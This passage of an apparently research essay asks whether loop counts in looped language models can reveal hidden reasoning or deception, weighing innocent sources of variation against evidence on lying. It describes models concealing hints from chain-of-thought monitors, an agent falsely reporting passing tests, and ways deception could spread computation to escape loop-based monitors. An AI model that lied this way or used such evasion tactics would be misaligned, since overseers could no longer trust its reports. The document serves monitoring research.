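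The critics were mainly worried about future increases in recurrence. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He accepted that the limited recurrence described in the report would leave Astra reliant on written reasoning, but feared that OpenAI would scale it up until the model hardly needed to write anything. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, warned that OpenAI would be able to increase the recurrence massively.

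Ouro offers some evidence that a developer can raise the loop count after training. Wang and colleagues ran its reasoning versions at six and eight loops, beyond the four used in training, and performance stayed comparable on most tasks. But it mostly didn't improve, so a developer would have had little reason to run the extra loops.

The defenders mainly argued that a model's effective depth matters more than whether it loops. A commentator who posts as xuan agreed, but said that evidence of about 100 passes per token would be a reason to reconsider. The argument persuaded some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad if true, but welcomed Pachocki's figure as a sign that the increase in depth was minor. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but thought a slide towards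 many loops would be very bad.

The defenders seem right about the current Astra if Pachocki's figure is accurate. But outsiders can't check the figure, and they might not notice if OpenAI later raised the loop limit. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball compared the dispute to arguing on social media about a company's finances instead of relying on audited accounts. Ball wants laws that would let independent experts examine such design decisions and report to the government and the public. The loop limit and the stopping rule would be obvious things to include in a report on a looped model.

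It is also unclear whether looping contributed to Astra's drop in monitorability. AISI estimated the length of competition mathematics problems that each model could solve half the time without writing any reasoning. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI attributes the drop to greater capability rather than architecture. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that the drop is too large for capability gains alone to explain, and considers recurrence one of several possible causes. A direct test would compare Astra with a version trained without loops, which only OpenAI could build.

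### Why a small loop count leaves little to read

Even if OpenAI shared Astra's loop counts, they might be of little use. A count that can take n values carries at most log₂(n) bits of information. If Astra runs the same number of loops for every token, such as three, then n is 1 and the count carries 0 bits, so a monitor that reads only the count would get no information.

A loop count that varies from one to four carries at most two bits per token, and it reaches that maximum only if all four values are equally common. If 95% of tokens run four loops and the rest run three, it carries about 0.29 bits. When Popescu and colleagues chose the threshold of Ouro-1.4B's gate separately for each benchmark, the model averaged 3.94 loops out of four on HellaSwag, so at least 94% of the examples must have run all four. On ARC-Challenge the average was 2.65, which leaves more room for variation.

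A low limit also hides differences among the hardest tokens. With a limit of four loops, a token that needs four and one that would have used ten both have a count of 4, even though the second matters most for detecting hidden planning. Raising the limit would distinguish them, but it would also let the model do more hidden reasoning.

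## Learning what moves the signal in innocent use

Once a team knows that its system's signal varies, it can collect readings from ordinary, honest use to learn what is normal. The coding agent that answered "Yes" may have used far more loops on that token than on its others, but this is weak evidence of hidden reasoning if honest agents do the same whenever they answer a question about a test log.

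The same readings help test the second inference in the argument from a high loop count to deceit, that more computation means harder reasoning. So far, that inference holds up well on artificial puzzles but badly on ordinary language.

### A baseline from a small model

Logan's convergence study gives a clear picture of a baseline, though its model has only 57 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Huginn. Logan trained it on 12.9 billion tokens of educational web pages, and the whole study took about 100 hours on one graphics card. Logan trained the model only once, so nobody knows how much the figures would change with a different random start.

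In this model, the share of tokens still changing fell from 10% at loop 8 to 1.4% at loop 10 and 0.1% at loop 16. A monitor that flagged every token still changing at loop 8 would flag about 100 tokens in an honest 1,000-token text. Waiting until loop 10 would cut this to about 14, but almost every long answer would still raise an alarm, so one late token is very weak evidence of hidden reasoning in such a model.

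These figures also come from text the model was reading, but text the model writes is usually more important for monitoring. Olszowiec and colleagues found that Ouro-1.4B had reached its final top choice after one loop for 66% of prompt tokens and about 80% of answer tokens. Five of the other seven models showed the same pattern, while Huginn and LoopUS showed the reverse. A coding agent spends much of its time reading logs and files, so a team should keep separate baselines for what the agent reads and what it writes.

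The type of token matters too. Logan stopped each token once its prediction had settled, and averaged the stopping loops by type:

| Token type | Average stopping loop |
|---|---|
| Space | 3.58 |
| Numeral | 3.81 |
| Punctuation | 4.16 |
| Word | 4.25 |

(These averages are well below the median convergence depth of six, probably because this stopping rule used a looser cut-off.)

These small differences can add up to a misleading gap between two answers. For example, a code answer with 40% spaces, 10% numerals, 20% punctuation and 30% words would average 3.92 loops per token. A prose answer with 85% words, 12% punctuation and 3% numerals would average 4.23. The prose would average about 0.3 loops more per token even if both answers were equally easy for the model.

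A baseline for token types may not carry over to other kinds of text. In an even smaller model that Logan trained on children's stories, the model used the most loops on numerals. Logan attributes this to the simple sums in the stories, where extra computation on numbers helps, whereas numbers on web pages are often isolated facts that the model can't work out. Test logs contain both kinds of number, so the team would need to measure them directly.

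Logan also compared two ways of deciding when a token had finished. Stopping each token when its prediction settled took an average of 4.94 loops and gave the same prediction quality as running eight loops for every token. A small component trained to predict from a single state whether the top choice would change again needed an average of 7.99 loops to do as well. This suggests that a monitor should measure changes directly where it can, rather than rely on a component trained to predict them.

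### Position and presentation

A token's position in the text is only weakly related to its convergence depth, at least in Huginn. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* by Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) reports a correlation of 0.14 between the two, so position accounts for only about 2% of the variation in rank (0.14² ≈ 0.02).

The way the input reaches the model can matter much more. *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Hierarchical Visual Cues Injection* (2026) applied Huginn's stopping rule to a model that answers questions about images, with a limit of 32 loops. The model averaged between 24.8 and 25.5 loops on the first token of its answer across four question sets, so the choice of set made almost no difference. A version with extra visual cues averaged between 14.5 and 18.1 loops on the same sets. Some of the drop may come from differences in training rather than from the cues. Even so,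 changing how an agent receives screenshots could reduce its loop count by a third without changing its honesty.

### Puzzles with a known difficulty

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) showed in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* that extra loops help Huginn with reasoning problems, but they set the loop count themselves. To use loop counts for monitoring, we need to know whether a model takes more loops on harder questions when the count isn't fixed in advance.

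To test this, researchers need questions whose difficulty they can count. Moosa and colleagues used several kinds:

- arithmetic expressions with 3 to 16 operations
- networks of 3 to 30 items, where the model had to list everything that a given item depends on
- 23 standard computing tasks, such as sorting a list

Training rewarded correct answers and penalised loops, with no indication of which questions were hard. The models still learned to use more loops on larger problems, both when they chose the loop count in advance and when they decided after each loop whether to continue.

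They also looked at single tokens, using an artificial language with a known grammar. A separate program worked out the grammatical structure of each sentence, and they counted how many multiplications the program needed at each token. The correlation between this count and the model's expected loops was 0.65 for the version that set its loop count in advance and 0.49 for the one that determined it along the way. The link therefore exists for individual tokens but is loose, since a correlation of 0.49 leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

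In the arithmetic puzzles of Moosa and colleagues, loop counts can vary widely for the same operator even in innocent use. The expressions put each operator before its two numbers, so + × 3 4 × 5 6 means (3 × 4) + (5 × 6). Moosa and colleagues fitted a formula to the loop counts of the version that chose them in advance. For this expression, it gives about 1.4 loops for the first × and 5.0 for the second. By the time the model reaches the second ×, it has everything it needs to calculate 3 × 4, and the extra loops suggest that it does some of that work there. A monitor that knew only the average for × might flag the second one as suspicious. The formula explains about 63% of the variation in loops on such tokens, so individual counts can differ from these typical values.

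Popescu and colleagues ran a similar test on expressions with up to ten operations, but compared several signals. Two of these, entropy and margin, measure uncertainty about the answer. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens, and the margin is the gap between the scores of the two leading tokens. The researchers scored how closely each signal followed the number of operations, with 1 meaning perfect agreement in the expected direction. They tested models that gave every loop equal weight in training and models that gave early loops more weight.

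| Signal | Equal weight | More weight on early loops |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Margin | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| KL divergence between loops | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Change in state | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The near-perfect scores probably come from comparing the average for each number of operations, so single expressions could still overlap a lot. The change in state was also unreliable, because its score varied widely over three training runs. The two signals that tracked difficulty best, entropy and margin, don't depend on looping, which is a problem for anyone looking for hidden reasoning. A monitor could measure both at the output of an ordinary model.

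Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, tested chains of facts instead of sums. The model had 30 million parameters and had learned 2,000 invented facts linking 200 entities. A question could require up to ten of these facts in a row, much as "Who taught Anna's neighbour?" requires two. The correct answer typically became the top choice at loop 1 for chains of one or two facts, at loop 2 for three to five, at loop 3 for six to eight, and at loop 4 for nine or ten. It rarely lost that position in later loops. The count rises with difficulty here, but only coarsely, so a monitor would see the same typical value for a chain of three facts as for a chain of five.

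### Ordinary language

The link largely disappears when the questions are in ordinary language. Olszowiec and colleagues gave eight looped models 270 competition mathematics problems, which the benchmark's creators had graded from level 1 to level 5. Between the easiest and hardest levels, the number of flips per token changed by less than 0.08 in every model, and the share of tokens whose state settled changed by less than three percentage points. In Ouro-1.4B, the loop at which the halting gate's output peaked moved by only 0.08 loops.

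Huginn was an exception on simple sums, though not on the graded problems. Its average rose from 1.3 flips per token with one-digit numbers to 1.7 with three-digit numbers. The extra flips may not be extra steps of hidden calculation. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) also used arithmetic problems and found no clear hidden chain of thought in Huginn, though its methods could have missed some steps. Huginn also did much better on school mathematics when it could write its reasoning down.

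The decision loop has little room to vary either. In six of the eight models, between 76% and 89% of answer tokens reached their final top choice at the first loop. In LoopUS, 96% had reached it by the second. Only Huginn's tokens settled gradually, with 33% at their final choice at loop 1 and 90% by loop 8 to 11, depending on the prompts.

The halting gates make the models appear to need many more loops to choose an answer than they do. In the four Ouro models, the top choice stopped changing after 1.4 to 1.8 loops on average, but the gate fired 3.2 to 4.1 loops later. LoopUS's gate fired 16.6 loops after the decision. Part of Ouro's delay comes from the test, which ran two more loops than Ouro had in training and required the gate's output to stay above 0.5, a strict requirement for this gate. The delay still shows that a gate that fires late is poor evidence that the model is undecided.

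Moosa and colleagues found the same weakness in their own method when they moved from puzzles to language. They added their two stopping mechanisms to a looped version of Llama, a widely used open model, and limited it to eight loops. They trained it on 5 billion tokens of mathematical text and tested it on school mathematics questions that they could make harder by adding one or two clauses.

| Question | Accuracy, deciding after each loop | Average loops | Accuracy, choosing in advance | Average loops |
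|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.7% | 4.11 | 45.7% | 6.06 |
| One extra clause | 23.0% | 4.11 | 24.1% | 6.00 |
| Two extra clauses | 5.1% | 4.00 | 5.8% | 5.98 |

The questions became so hard that the models got almost all of them wrong, and the loop count fell slightly.

Ouro's gate doesn't show a clear link with difficulty either. The figures below come from Popescu and colleagues, who chose a stopping threshold for each model and benchmark.

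| Benchmark | Loops, Ouro-1.4B | Accuracy | Loops, Ouro-2.6B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 3.94 | 72.8% | 2.93 | 77.5% |
| MMLU | 3.75 | 67.6% | 3.33 | 74.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.43 | 74.7% | 2.49 | 81.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 3.13 | 42.8% | 3.78 | 43.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 2.72 | 82.9% | 3.68 | 87.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.65 | 59.8% | 3.38 | 66.6% |

ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are the easy and hard halves of one collection of science questions. Both models did over 20 points worse on the hard half, yet both used fewer loops on it. The comparison is confounded, because the thresholds differed and the hard questions came with 25 worked examples instead of 8. Of the six benchmarks, HellaSwag needs the most loops in the smaller model but ranks fifth in the larger one, and the rank correlation between the two models' orderings is −0.6. Six benchmarks are too few to show a real reversal,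 but they do show that a team shouldn't use a baseline from another model, even one from the same family.

The kind of request moved the decision loop much more than difficulty moved any of these signals. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a version of Ouro tuned for reasoning, Olszowiec and colleagues found that 83% of answer tokens on the mathematics problems were final after one loop, compared with 61% on a mixture of 200 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The other seven models all had a smaller gap in the same direction. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a monitor that flagged every token not yet final after one loop would flag 17% of tokens on the mathematics problems and 39% on the mixed requests.

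It isn't clear why the readings are higher. The researchers did not report the harmful and harmless requests separately, so danger may have nothing to do with it. The cause may instead be that a prose reply can usually continue in several equally good ways, while a calculation often has only one correct next symbol. Either way, a monitor would record higher readings on the subjects where people are most inclined to suspect misconduct.

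### Why the results differ

The biggest difference is probably what "harder" means. In the puzzles, a harder question requires more steps before the model can produce a correct answer token. A hard mathematics problem in ordinary language still contains many easy tokens, such as "therefore" or a number copied from the line above. The model can also write out its working, so a harder problem may lead to more tokens rather than more loops per token. Moosa and colleagues removed the written solutions from their computing tasks, so the model had to do the work inside its loops.

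Averages could also hide a real effect. An average rise of 0.08 flips per token would result if 4% of tokens had two extra flips each and the rest had none. In a 500-token solution, that is 20 tokens, and they might be the ones where the model does something difficult. So the results from the eight models rule out a large general rise in flips, but not a concentrated one. To test for a concentrated rise, someone would need to mark the difficult tokens in ordinary text in advance, and there is no agreed way to do that.

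Training matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Olszowiec and colleagues suggest that developers would have to train a model explicitly to spend more computation on harder inputs. Moosa and colleagues trained their Llama model to do this, but its loop count still didn't rise with difficulty. The models behind the table of signals above had no gate and no penalty for loops, yet their entropy followed difficulty closely. Explicit training therefore seems insufficient to produce the link in ordinary language and unnecessary in puzzles.

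Less visible details of training can still change the baseline. Huang and colleagues trained two models of the same design at five loops. Training adjusted the first model using the effects of all five loops, and the second using only the last two. They then ran both for 64 loops. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by over 25% in the first model and by no more than 2% in the second, where training had made the states settle. An auditor is unlikely to hear about this choice, although it determines whether a state that keeps moving is normal.

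The size of the loop also affects how much a count can reveal. One loop of Ouro-1.4B runs 24 layers, the same number as six loops of Huginn's four-layer block. A calculation that takes 20 layers would fit inside Ouro's first loop without changing its decision loop, but it could spread over several of Huginn's loops. This fits with Huginn being the only model whose flips rose with harder sums. It doesn't explain Rec-OLMo, which has only six layers in its block and still decides most tokens at loop 1.

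Finally, the studies measured different things. On the graded mathematics problems, Olszowiec and colleagues compared flips, settling and the gate, but not entropy or margin, the two signals that did best on the arithmetic puzzles. Loop counts can also vary with the halting rule, even for the same model and questions. Popescu and colleagues found that Ouro-1.4B averaged 3.94 loops on HellaSwag with its gate and 3.13 with a rule based on the change in state, while accuracy differed by only 0.1 points.

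On this evidence, a team could reasonably treat a high loop count as a sign of harder computation if the model answers without written working and the team has confirmed the link on similar questions. The evidence does not justify assuming the link in ordinary conversation or long written solutions.

### Extra loops without progress

A high loop count can also mean that the model cannot solve the problem. Moosa and colleagues trained their models on only some input sizes for each computing task, then tested them on sizes in between and beyond. The loop count still rose with problem size, but accuracy dropped sharply, even for sizes between two that the model had handled well. The models seem to have learned a separate solution for each size rather than a general method.

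Popescu and colleagues similarly found that the model stayed uncertain for more loops on expressions with more operations than any in training. A coding agent might react the same way to an unfamiliar log format or an unusually long list of tests. But the school mathematics questions with added clauses show that failure doesn't always raise the count, so a normal count doesn't prove that the model understood its input.

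Asking the agent a neutral question about the same log, such as how many tests the log lists, can help separate confusion from deception. If the loop count is high for that answer too, the log itself is the likely cause. Checking whether the original answer was correct won't separate the two, because a confused agent and a lying one can both give a wrong answer after many loops.

Extra loops can also make predictions worse. Olszowiec and colleagues compared how the two reasoning-tuned Ouro models predicted the next prompt token after the first loop and after the last. Looping corrected 7.0% of the smaller model's predictions and spoiled 9.1%, while in the larger model it corrected 3.9% and spoiled 6.3%. The researchers again ran two more loops than the models had in training, but on most sets of prompts the predictions were best at loop 1 or 2. So on a token with several flips, the model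 may have started with the right prediction and then changed to a wrong one.

The state can also move without affecting the output. In Lam-Muir's model, the state moved about twice as far per loop after the correct answer appeared as it had before. Almost all of this movement changed the state's size but not its direction, and the output step ignores overall size. When Lam-Muir divided each change by the size of the state, the movement after the answer was only 0.4 times the movement before it. Measured by direction alone, it was 0.06 times. Someone monitoring only the raw distance would therefore have wrongly concluded that the model did the most work after it had reached the answer. Lam-Muir at first took a dip in movement around the decision as a sign that the computation had become less active, but withdrew this interpretation after checking other measures.

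### Controlling for innocent causes

The simplest control is a set of closely matched honest runs. For the agent's "Yes", the team could collect runs in which the same model reads a log of similar length and format, but one where all the tests did pass, and answers the same question with the same word. This removes most differences in token type, subject and wording. The team should also include honest answers about messy logs, or the baseline will contain only easy cases.

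Close matches are hard to find for everything an agent writes, so a team may prefer to predict the reading from several causes together and examine the variation they don't explain. Moosa and colleagues did this for their network puzzles, using features such as the size of the network and how many items depended on the current one. The features explained about 70% of the variation in expected loops. The other 30% had no known cause, even though the task was artificial, the researchers could see the whole problem, and nobody had trained the model to deceive. The unexplained share will probably be larger in ordinary use, and a team would have to distinguish any trace of deception from the rest of that variation.

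The table lists innocent causes of a high reading, with the control that seems most practical for each.

| Innocent cause | What it can do | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Type of token | Words took 0.7 loops more than spaces in Logan's model | Compare with the same word, or at least the same type, in the same kind of text |
| Reading rather than writing | Most models decide later on prompt tokens than on their own answers | Keep separate baselines for prompts, files and answers |
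| Position in the text | Very little in Huginn | Match roughly by length |
| Subject or style of the request | 39% of tokens undecided after loop 1, against 17% for mathematics, in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | Collect honest answers on the same subjects, including refusals |
| Several equally good wordings | Can raise entropy and cause flips between synonyms | Record the leading candidates and group those that mean the same |
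| A larger or harder problem | More loops on puzzles, with no clear effect in ordinary language | Vary the number of steps and keep the wording fixed |
| Work that falls due at one token | About 5.0 loops for one × and 1.4 for another in the same expression | Compare tokens at the same point in similar tasks |
| Unfamiliar input | More loops, followed by a wrong answer | Ask a neutral question about the same input |
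| Changed presentation of the input | 7 to 11 fewer loops with added visual cues | Collect a new baseline when the format changes |
| Stopping rule or threshold | 3.94 or 3.13 loops on the same questions | Keep the rule fixed, or recalculate every reading under one rule |
| Different model or version | A different order of benchmarks in the two Ouro models | Collect a new baseline for each version |
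| Growth in the size of the state | Twice as much movement after the answer as before it | Measure the change in direction or in the output |

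## Whether deception should need extra loops

Controlling for innocent causes only helps a monitor if deception adds something to the signal. The usual reason to expect this is that lying looks like more work than telling the truth. To answer honestly, the coding agent has to work out whether every test passed and report the result. To lie, it has to do more:

1. work out what the log shows, since an agent that misreads the log is mistaken rather than lying
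2. keep the true answer from coming out
3. build a false answer that the user will believe
4. check the false answer against whatever else the user can see, such as the agent's earlier messages

Extra work raises the loop count only if it has to happen in sequence. A layer can do many computations in parallel, so a model that worked out the true and false answers together would do more computation without needing more loops. Some of the steps seem to depend on each other, since an agent can't check a cover story before it has one. But even these steps would need extra loops only if they didn't fit in the loops the model would run anyway. Ouro-1.4B's top choice usually stops changing after one loop, so the model may have three more loops available for them.

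### What response times show in people

Psychologists have tested a similar argument on people, using response time to measure effort. In *Lying Takes Time* (2017), Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues combined 114 computerised studies, with a total of 3,307 participants. In the most common type of study, people answer the same questions truthfully or falsely depending on a cue, such as the colour of the text. Where average times were available, lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truths.

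The standard measure of such a gap is the effect size d, here the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gap across people. It was 1.256, or 1.049 after a correction for weak results that probably went unpublished. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, a d of 1.049 means that about 85% of people are slower when they lie. But this compares each person's average over at least 20 lies with their average over at least 20 truths, so a monitor that has to classify a single "Yes" would do much worse.

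The gap also depends on the setting. Two earlier reviews, mostly of interviews, found effects of only 0.02 and 0.13. Suchotzki and colleagues attribute these small effects to crude timing and too few measurements, but accept that their result may not carry over to face-to-face conversation. Later experiments are mixed. *Cognitive processes during deception about attitudes revisited*, a 2020 replication, found that people took 1.221 seconds to lie about statements they agreed with and 0.881 seconds to answer truthfully. In the 2021 experiment *Lie to my face*, where people lied to a partner on about half the trials, lies took 1.87 seconds and truths 1.89. Mapala, Warmelink and Linkenauger (2017) found that people answered faster on the questions where they had to lie.

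Countermeasures nearly removed the effect. In 17 studies where researchers explained the test or how to beat it, d was 0.128, not significantly different from zero. One successful trick is to slow down when telling the truth. The comparison is slightly unfair because nine of the 17 studies used the type of test with the smallest effect, but even that type had a d of 0.82 without countermeasures.

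Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues (2018), in *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?*, followed up with a test of the underlying theory. If lying uses up mental capacity, a second burden, such as remembering a string of letters, should slow lies more than truths. Across 21 studies it did the opposite:

| | Truths | Lies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added burden | 1,019 ms | 1,205 ms | 186 ms |
| Added burden | 1,054 ms | 1,201 ms | 147 ms |

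Lying was still slower, so this doesn't refute the basic finding, but it does count against the idea that liars are close to the limit of their capacity. If looped models behaved the same way, giving an agent a harder task to expose its lies would mostly raise the loop counts of its honest answers.

Whether the human result applies to looped models depends on why lying takes longer. Suchotzki and colleagues discuss memory, suppression of the truth, and switching between truth and lies as possible causes. Memory should matter less for a language model. A person has to keep the truth in mind while lying, but an agent can attend to the log and its earlier replies while they remain in its input. Switching has no obvious counterpart in a model that runs the same layers for every token.

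Suppression is a better candidate. In one experiment the review describes, people answered by moving a game controller, and when they lied, their hands first veered towards the truthful option. The counterpart in a looped model would be "No" leading after the first loop and "Yes" overtaking it later. That would raise the decision loop and the flip count, but would raise the loop count only if the stopping rule responded to the late change. This pattern also requires the truth to be the model's default answer, which training could change.

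### Lies in models with a fixed depth

Ordinary models can't run extra layers for a lie, but a lie may still change what happens inside the layers. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, measured this with a quantity called residual rank. At each layer, the internal states of all the tokens in a text form a table with one row per token. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks this table down into patterns and gives each one a strength. Residual rank is the share of the total strength that lies outside the eight strongest patterns:

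residual rank = 1 − (sum of the eight largest strengths / sum of all strengths)

If the strengths add up to 100 and the top eight account for 80, the residual rank is 0.20. Nyoma averaged this over the layers. A higher value means a few patterns describe the states less well.

In the most relevant experiment, two models played a game in which they had to make the user believe something false, using lies they invented themselves. In the honest version, they had to help a teammate. Residual rank was higher when lying than in the honest version on all 24 facts for one model and all 11 for the other. It rose further, on average, when Nyoma told the models to make the lie sound natural and avoid suspicion.

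Residual rank therefore rose from truth to lie to concealed lie. This order is consistent with increasing effort, but the prompt that asked for concealment was also longer, and residual rank can rise with length. Nyoma warns against attributing the last increase to concealment alone.

The gap between truths and lies is more robust. In a separate test on a small model, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with repeated filler to match the length of the prompts that asked for lies. The honest average rose from 0.160 to 0.179, but the lies still averaged 0.238 and scored higher on all 20 facts. Length therefore explains about a quarter of the original gap. Some of the rest may come from the wording of the prompts, because repeated filler is much less varied than an instruction to play a role.

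Nyoma also tried to separate lying from being wrong. One copy of GPT-2, a small older model, learned to answer falsely when a trigger word appeared and truthfully otherwise. Another copy learned only the false answers. Residual rank averaged 0.165 for the triggered lies, 0.077 for the second copy's false answers and 0.076 for honest answers. Nyoma concludes that residual rank detects a conflict with known truth.

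That may be right, but only the triggered prompts contained the extra word, which matters in a short text. A ten-token prompt has at most ten patterns, so at most two fall outside the top eight. Adding two tokens would double that maximum to four. The filler test did not cover this experiment.

Even if residual rank detects lying, it doesn't show that lying needs more loops. GPT-2 small ran the same 12 layers for its triggered lies as for its honest answers. If anything, the result shows that a model can lie within its normal depth and still leave an internal trace.

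Another of Nyoma's measures is closer to a loop signal. It counts how many different tokens rank first as the state passes through the upper layers. In GPT-2 small, the count was higher for a random triggered lie than for a random honest answer 92% of the time. A looped model's flip count is similar, so it may be better than the loop count for detecting lies. But flips also happen without deception, and even residual rank rose for honest mistakes in the smallest chat model that Nyoma tested.

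In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) studied where a lie forms in a model. They told Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary model with 32 layers, to lie about simple facts, and passed its intermediate states to the output step to see which tokens they favoured. When the question was about the capital of Australia, "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared before the answer began, at the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply.

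To check that this mattered, the researchers switched off parts of the model. Switching off the non-attention parts of roughly the first 15 layers at the formatting tokens often made the model tell the truth. By blocking attention between particular tokens, they traced the rest of the process:

1. Around layer 10, the formatting tokens draw on the subject of the question.
2. Around layers 11 and 12, they draw on the instruction to lie.
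3. Around layer 13, the last token before the answer collects the result.

The researchers did not find that the model used the formatting tokens in the same way when it told the truth. Silencing 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced its rate of lying to that of ordinary mistakes.

So the model did do extra work when it lied, but at other tokens rather than in extra layers. A monitor that recorded only the token "Yes" could miss it. The lie also took shape early. Fifteen layers would fit within one loop of Ouro-1.4B but would take four of Huginn's. This is only a rough guide, because layers in different models don't necessarily do equal amounts of work. The model was also instructed to lie, and only about simple facts. An agent with its own reason to deceive might need more steps.

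### What happened when Ouro ran more loops

Wang and colleagues tested looped models directly, running the two reasoning-tuned Ouro models at 4, 6 and 8 loops on eight tasks with 50 to 192 questions each. Every prompt contained a hint. In five tasks, the hint was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it was a fact or preference that should affect the answer. They wanted to know whether the chain of thought would show that the model had used the hint. Some prompts included an instruction to conceal this, and others included a warning that a monitor was checking. A separate language model judged each chain of thought.

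The monitorability score has to allow for the model sometimes getting the right answer without the hint. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time with the hint and 40% without it. At least half of its right answers with the hint then depend on the hint. If the judge finds that 35% of all the right answers given with the hint openly rely on it, the score is 0.35 / 0.5 = 70%. The score is capped at 100% and covers only questions where the hint helped.

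The table gives the scores when the prompt told the models to conceal the hint.

| Task | 1.4B, 4 loops | 1.4B, 6 loops | 1.4B, 8 loops | 2.6B, 4 loops | 2.6B, 6 loops | 2.6B, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 65.2% | 41.8% | 73.6% | 79.3% | 57.9% |
| Science | 40.8% | 33.3% | 23.6% | 52.2% | 55.9% | 43.8% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 47.6% | 43.6% | 47.1% | 50.8% | 43.1% |
| Health | 39.4% | 54.7% | 59.3% | 39.3% | 38.0% | 32.9% |
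| Safety | 10.0% | 7.9% | 9.0% | 19.7% | 15.2% | 19.7% |
| Law | 93.2% | 94.5% | 94.6% | 92.8% | 92.0% | 90.3% |
| Knowledge | 92.2% | 93.2% | 89.1% | 93.9% | 95.9% | 92.0% |
| Preference | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 95.8% | 96.6% | 97.2% |

The smaller model's Logic score fell by 36 points, and its Science and Engineering scores fell by less. Its Health score rose by 20 points, and its scores on the other four tasks moved by three points or less. The larger model's scores on Logic, Science and Engineering rose at six loops before falling at eight. From four loops to eight, the average score across all eight tasks fell by 5.9 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger one.

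A lower score can mean that the chain of thought mentions the user's guess less often. In the transcripts for one logic puzzle, with a warning about a monitor, it mentioned the guess 22 times at four loops, 6 times at six loops and not at all at eight.

Wang and colleagues say they have not established why the scores fell. They found no significant correlation between the change in score and changes in accuracy or in the length of the reasoning. One possibility is that the extra loops let Ouro do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Another is that Ouro writes differently when it runs more loops than it did in training.

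Some results from runs without a request for concealment support the second explanation. In those runs, the smaller model's Science score fell from 49.5% to 32.8%, almost the same drop as with the request. On the Preference task, the judge also scored the final answers alone, and that score fell from 46% to 3%, although the chain of thought still revealed the hint every time. In one example, the final answer shrank from 156 tokens to 6 because the model left out the explanation that the prompt had asked for. The score can therefore fall because the model writes less, even if it is no better at hiding the hint.

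The experimenters set the loop count, so every token in a run had the same count, whether or not the model was concealing anything. The study suggests that extra loops may let a model reveal less, but it doesn't show that a deceiving model uses more loops when it sets the count itself. The result matters more to an operator choosing a loop limit than to someone setting an alarm on the loop counts of individual tokens.

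Looping alone didn't make a model harder to monitor. Nanbeige, which runs two loops, averaged 78.8% when told to conceal, while six non-looped models of similar size or depth averaged between 66.2% and 79.3%. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence. The instruction to conceal sometimes backfired. Nanbeige's score on Health rose from 80% to 100%, and in one example its reasoning included the line "we are to argue that it is correct without acknowledging the guess".

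Wang and colleagues also tested Huginn on school mathematics, at 4 to 64 loops. It scored below 1% at every depth, but this is weak evidence about hidden reasoning because Huginn barely followed the instructions. One answer included 11 − 6 − 2 = 15, apparently because Huginn copied the user's guess into an unrelated sum.

### Why deception may be cheap

Huginn's false sum took no planning, and many useful lies are almost as simple. If the log shows a failed test, the false answer to "Did all the tests pass?" is "Yes". The agent doesn't have to invent anything, and if the user never opens the log, it doesn't have to check its story either.

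Practice can further reduce the extra time it takes to lie. Hu, Chen and Fu (2012), in *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?*, had 16 people practise lying about their identity 360 times. The gap in response time between their lies and truths fell from 109 to 16 milliseconds and was no longer significant. Another group, who were only told to speed up their lies, still had a gap of 63 milliseconds. Other studies have found that the gap persists after practice, and *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects* (2021) describes the evidence as inconclusive.

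Preparation may have a similar effect. *Effects of Online Single Pulse Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (2022) found no difference between truths and lies in a card game, perhaps because participants knew well in advance which cards to lie about. A language model could get far more practice than these participants, since its training might include thousands of coding tasks that end with a report to the user.

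More complicated deception may also leave loop counts almost unchanged, because the model can spread the work over many tokens. Suppose a plan needs 40 extra loops. If the model ran them all on one token that normally takes four loops, the count would rise to 44, which any monitor would notice. Spread over a 400-token answer, they would add an average of only 0.1 loops per token, a third of the 0.3-loop difference between prose and code in the earlier example.

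Different tokens can handle separate parts of a plan in parallel, as the formatting tokens in Llama seem to do, but a long chain of dependent steps still has to fit within the effective depth or pass through the written text. That text might not reveal much of the plan. An agent could write an ordinary summary of the log, and its choice of what to mention could carry part of the plan forward.

A disposition learned in training may need no deliberation. Suppose training rewarded an agent whenever it reported that all tests had passed, and nobody checked the reports. The agent could come to report success by default after any test run. It would then need extra work to override the habit and report a failure, so the honest answer might take more loops than the lie. Research on people offers some support for this reversal. Suchotzki and colleagues describe experiments in which people who could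 earn money by cheating lied more when they were tired or short of time, which suggests that honesty was the harder choice.

Nyoma's triggered model provides some counterevidence. It had learned its lies in training, so it didn't need to plan them, yet its residual rank rose when it lied. If the trigger word itself doesn't explain the increase, even a habitual lie can change a model's internal states when the model also knows the truth. But the change appeared at a fixed depth, so it supports examining the model's states rather than counting loops.

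### Which lies might still need extra loops

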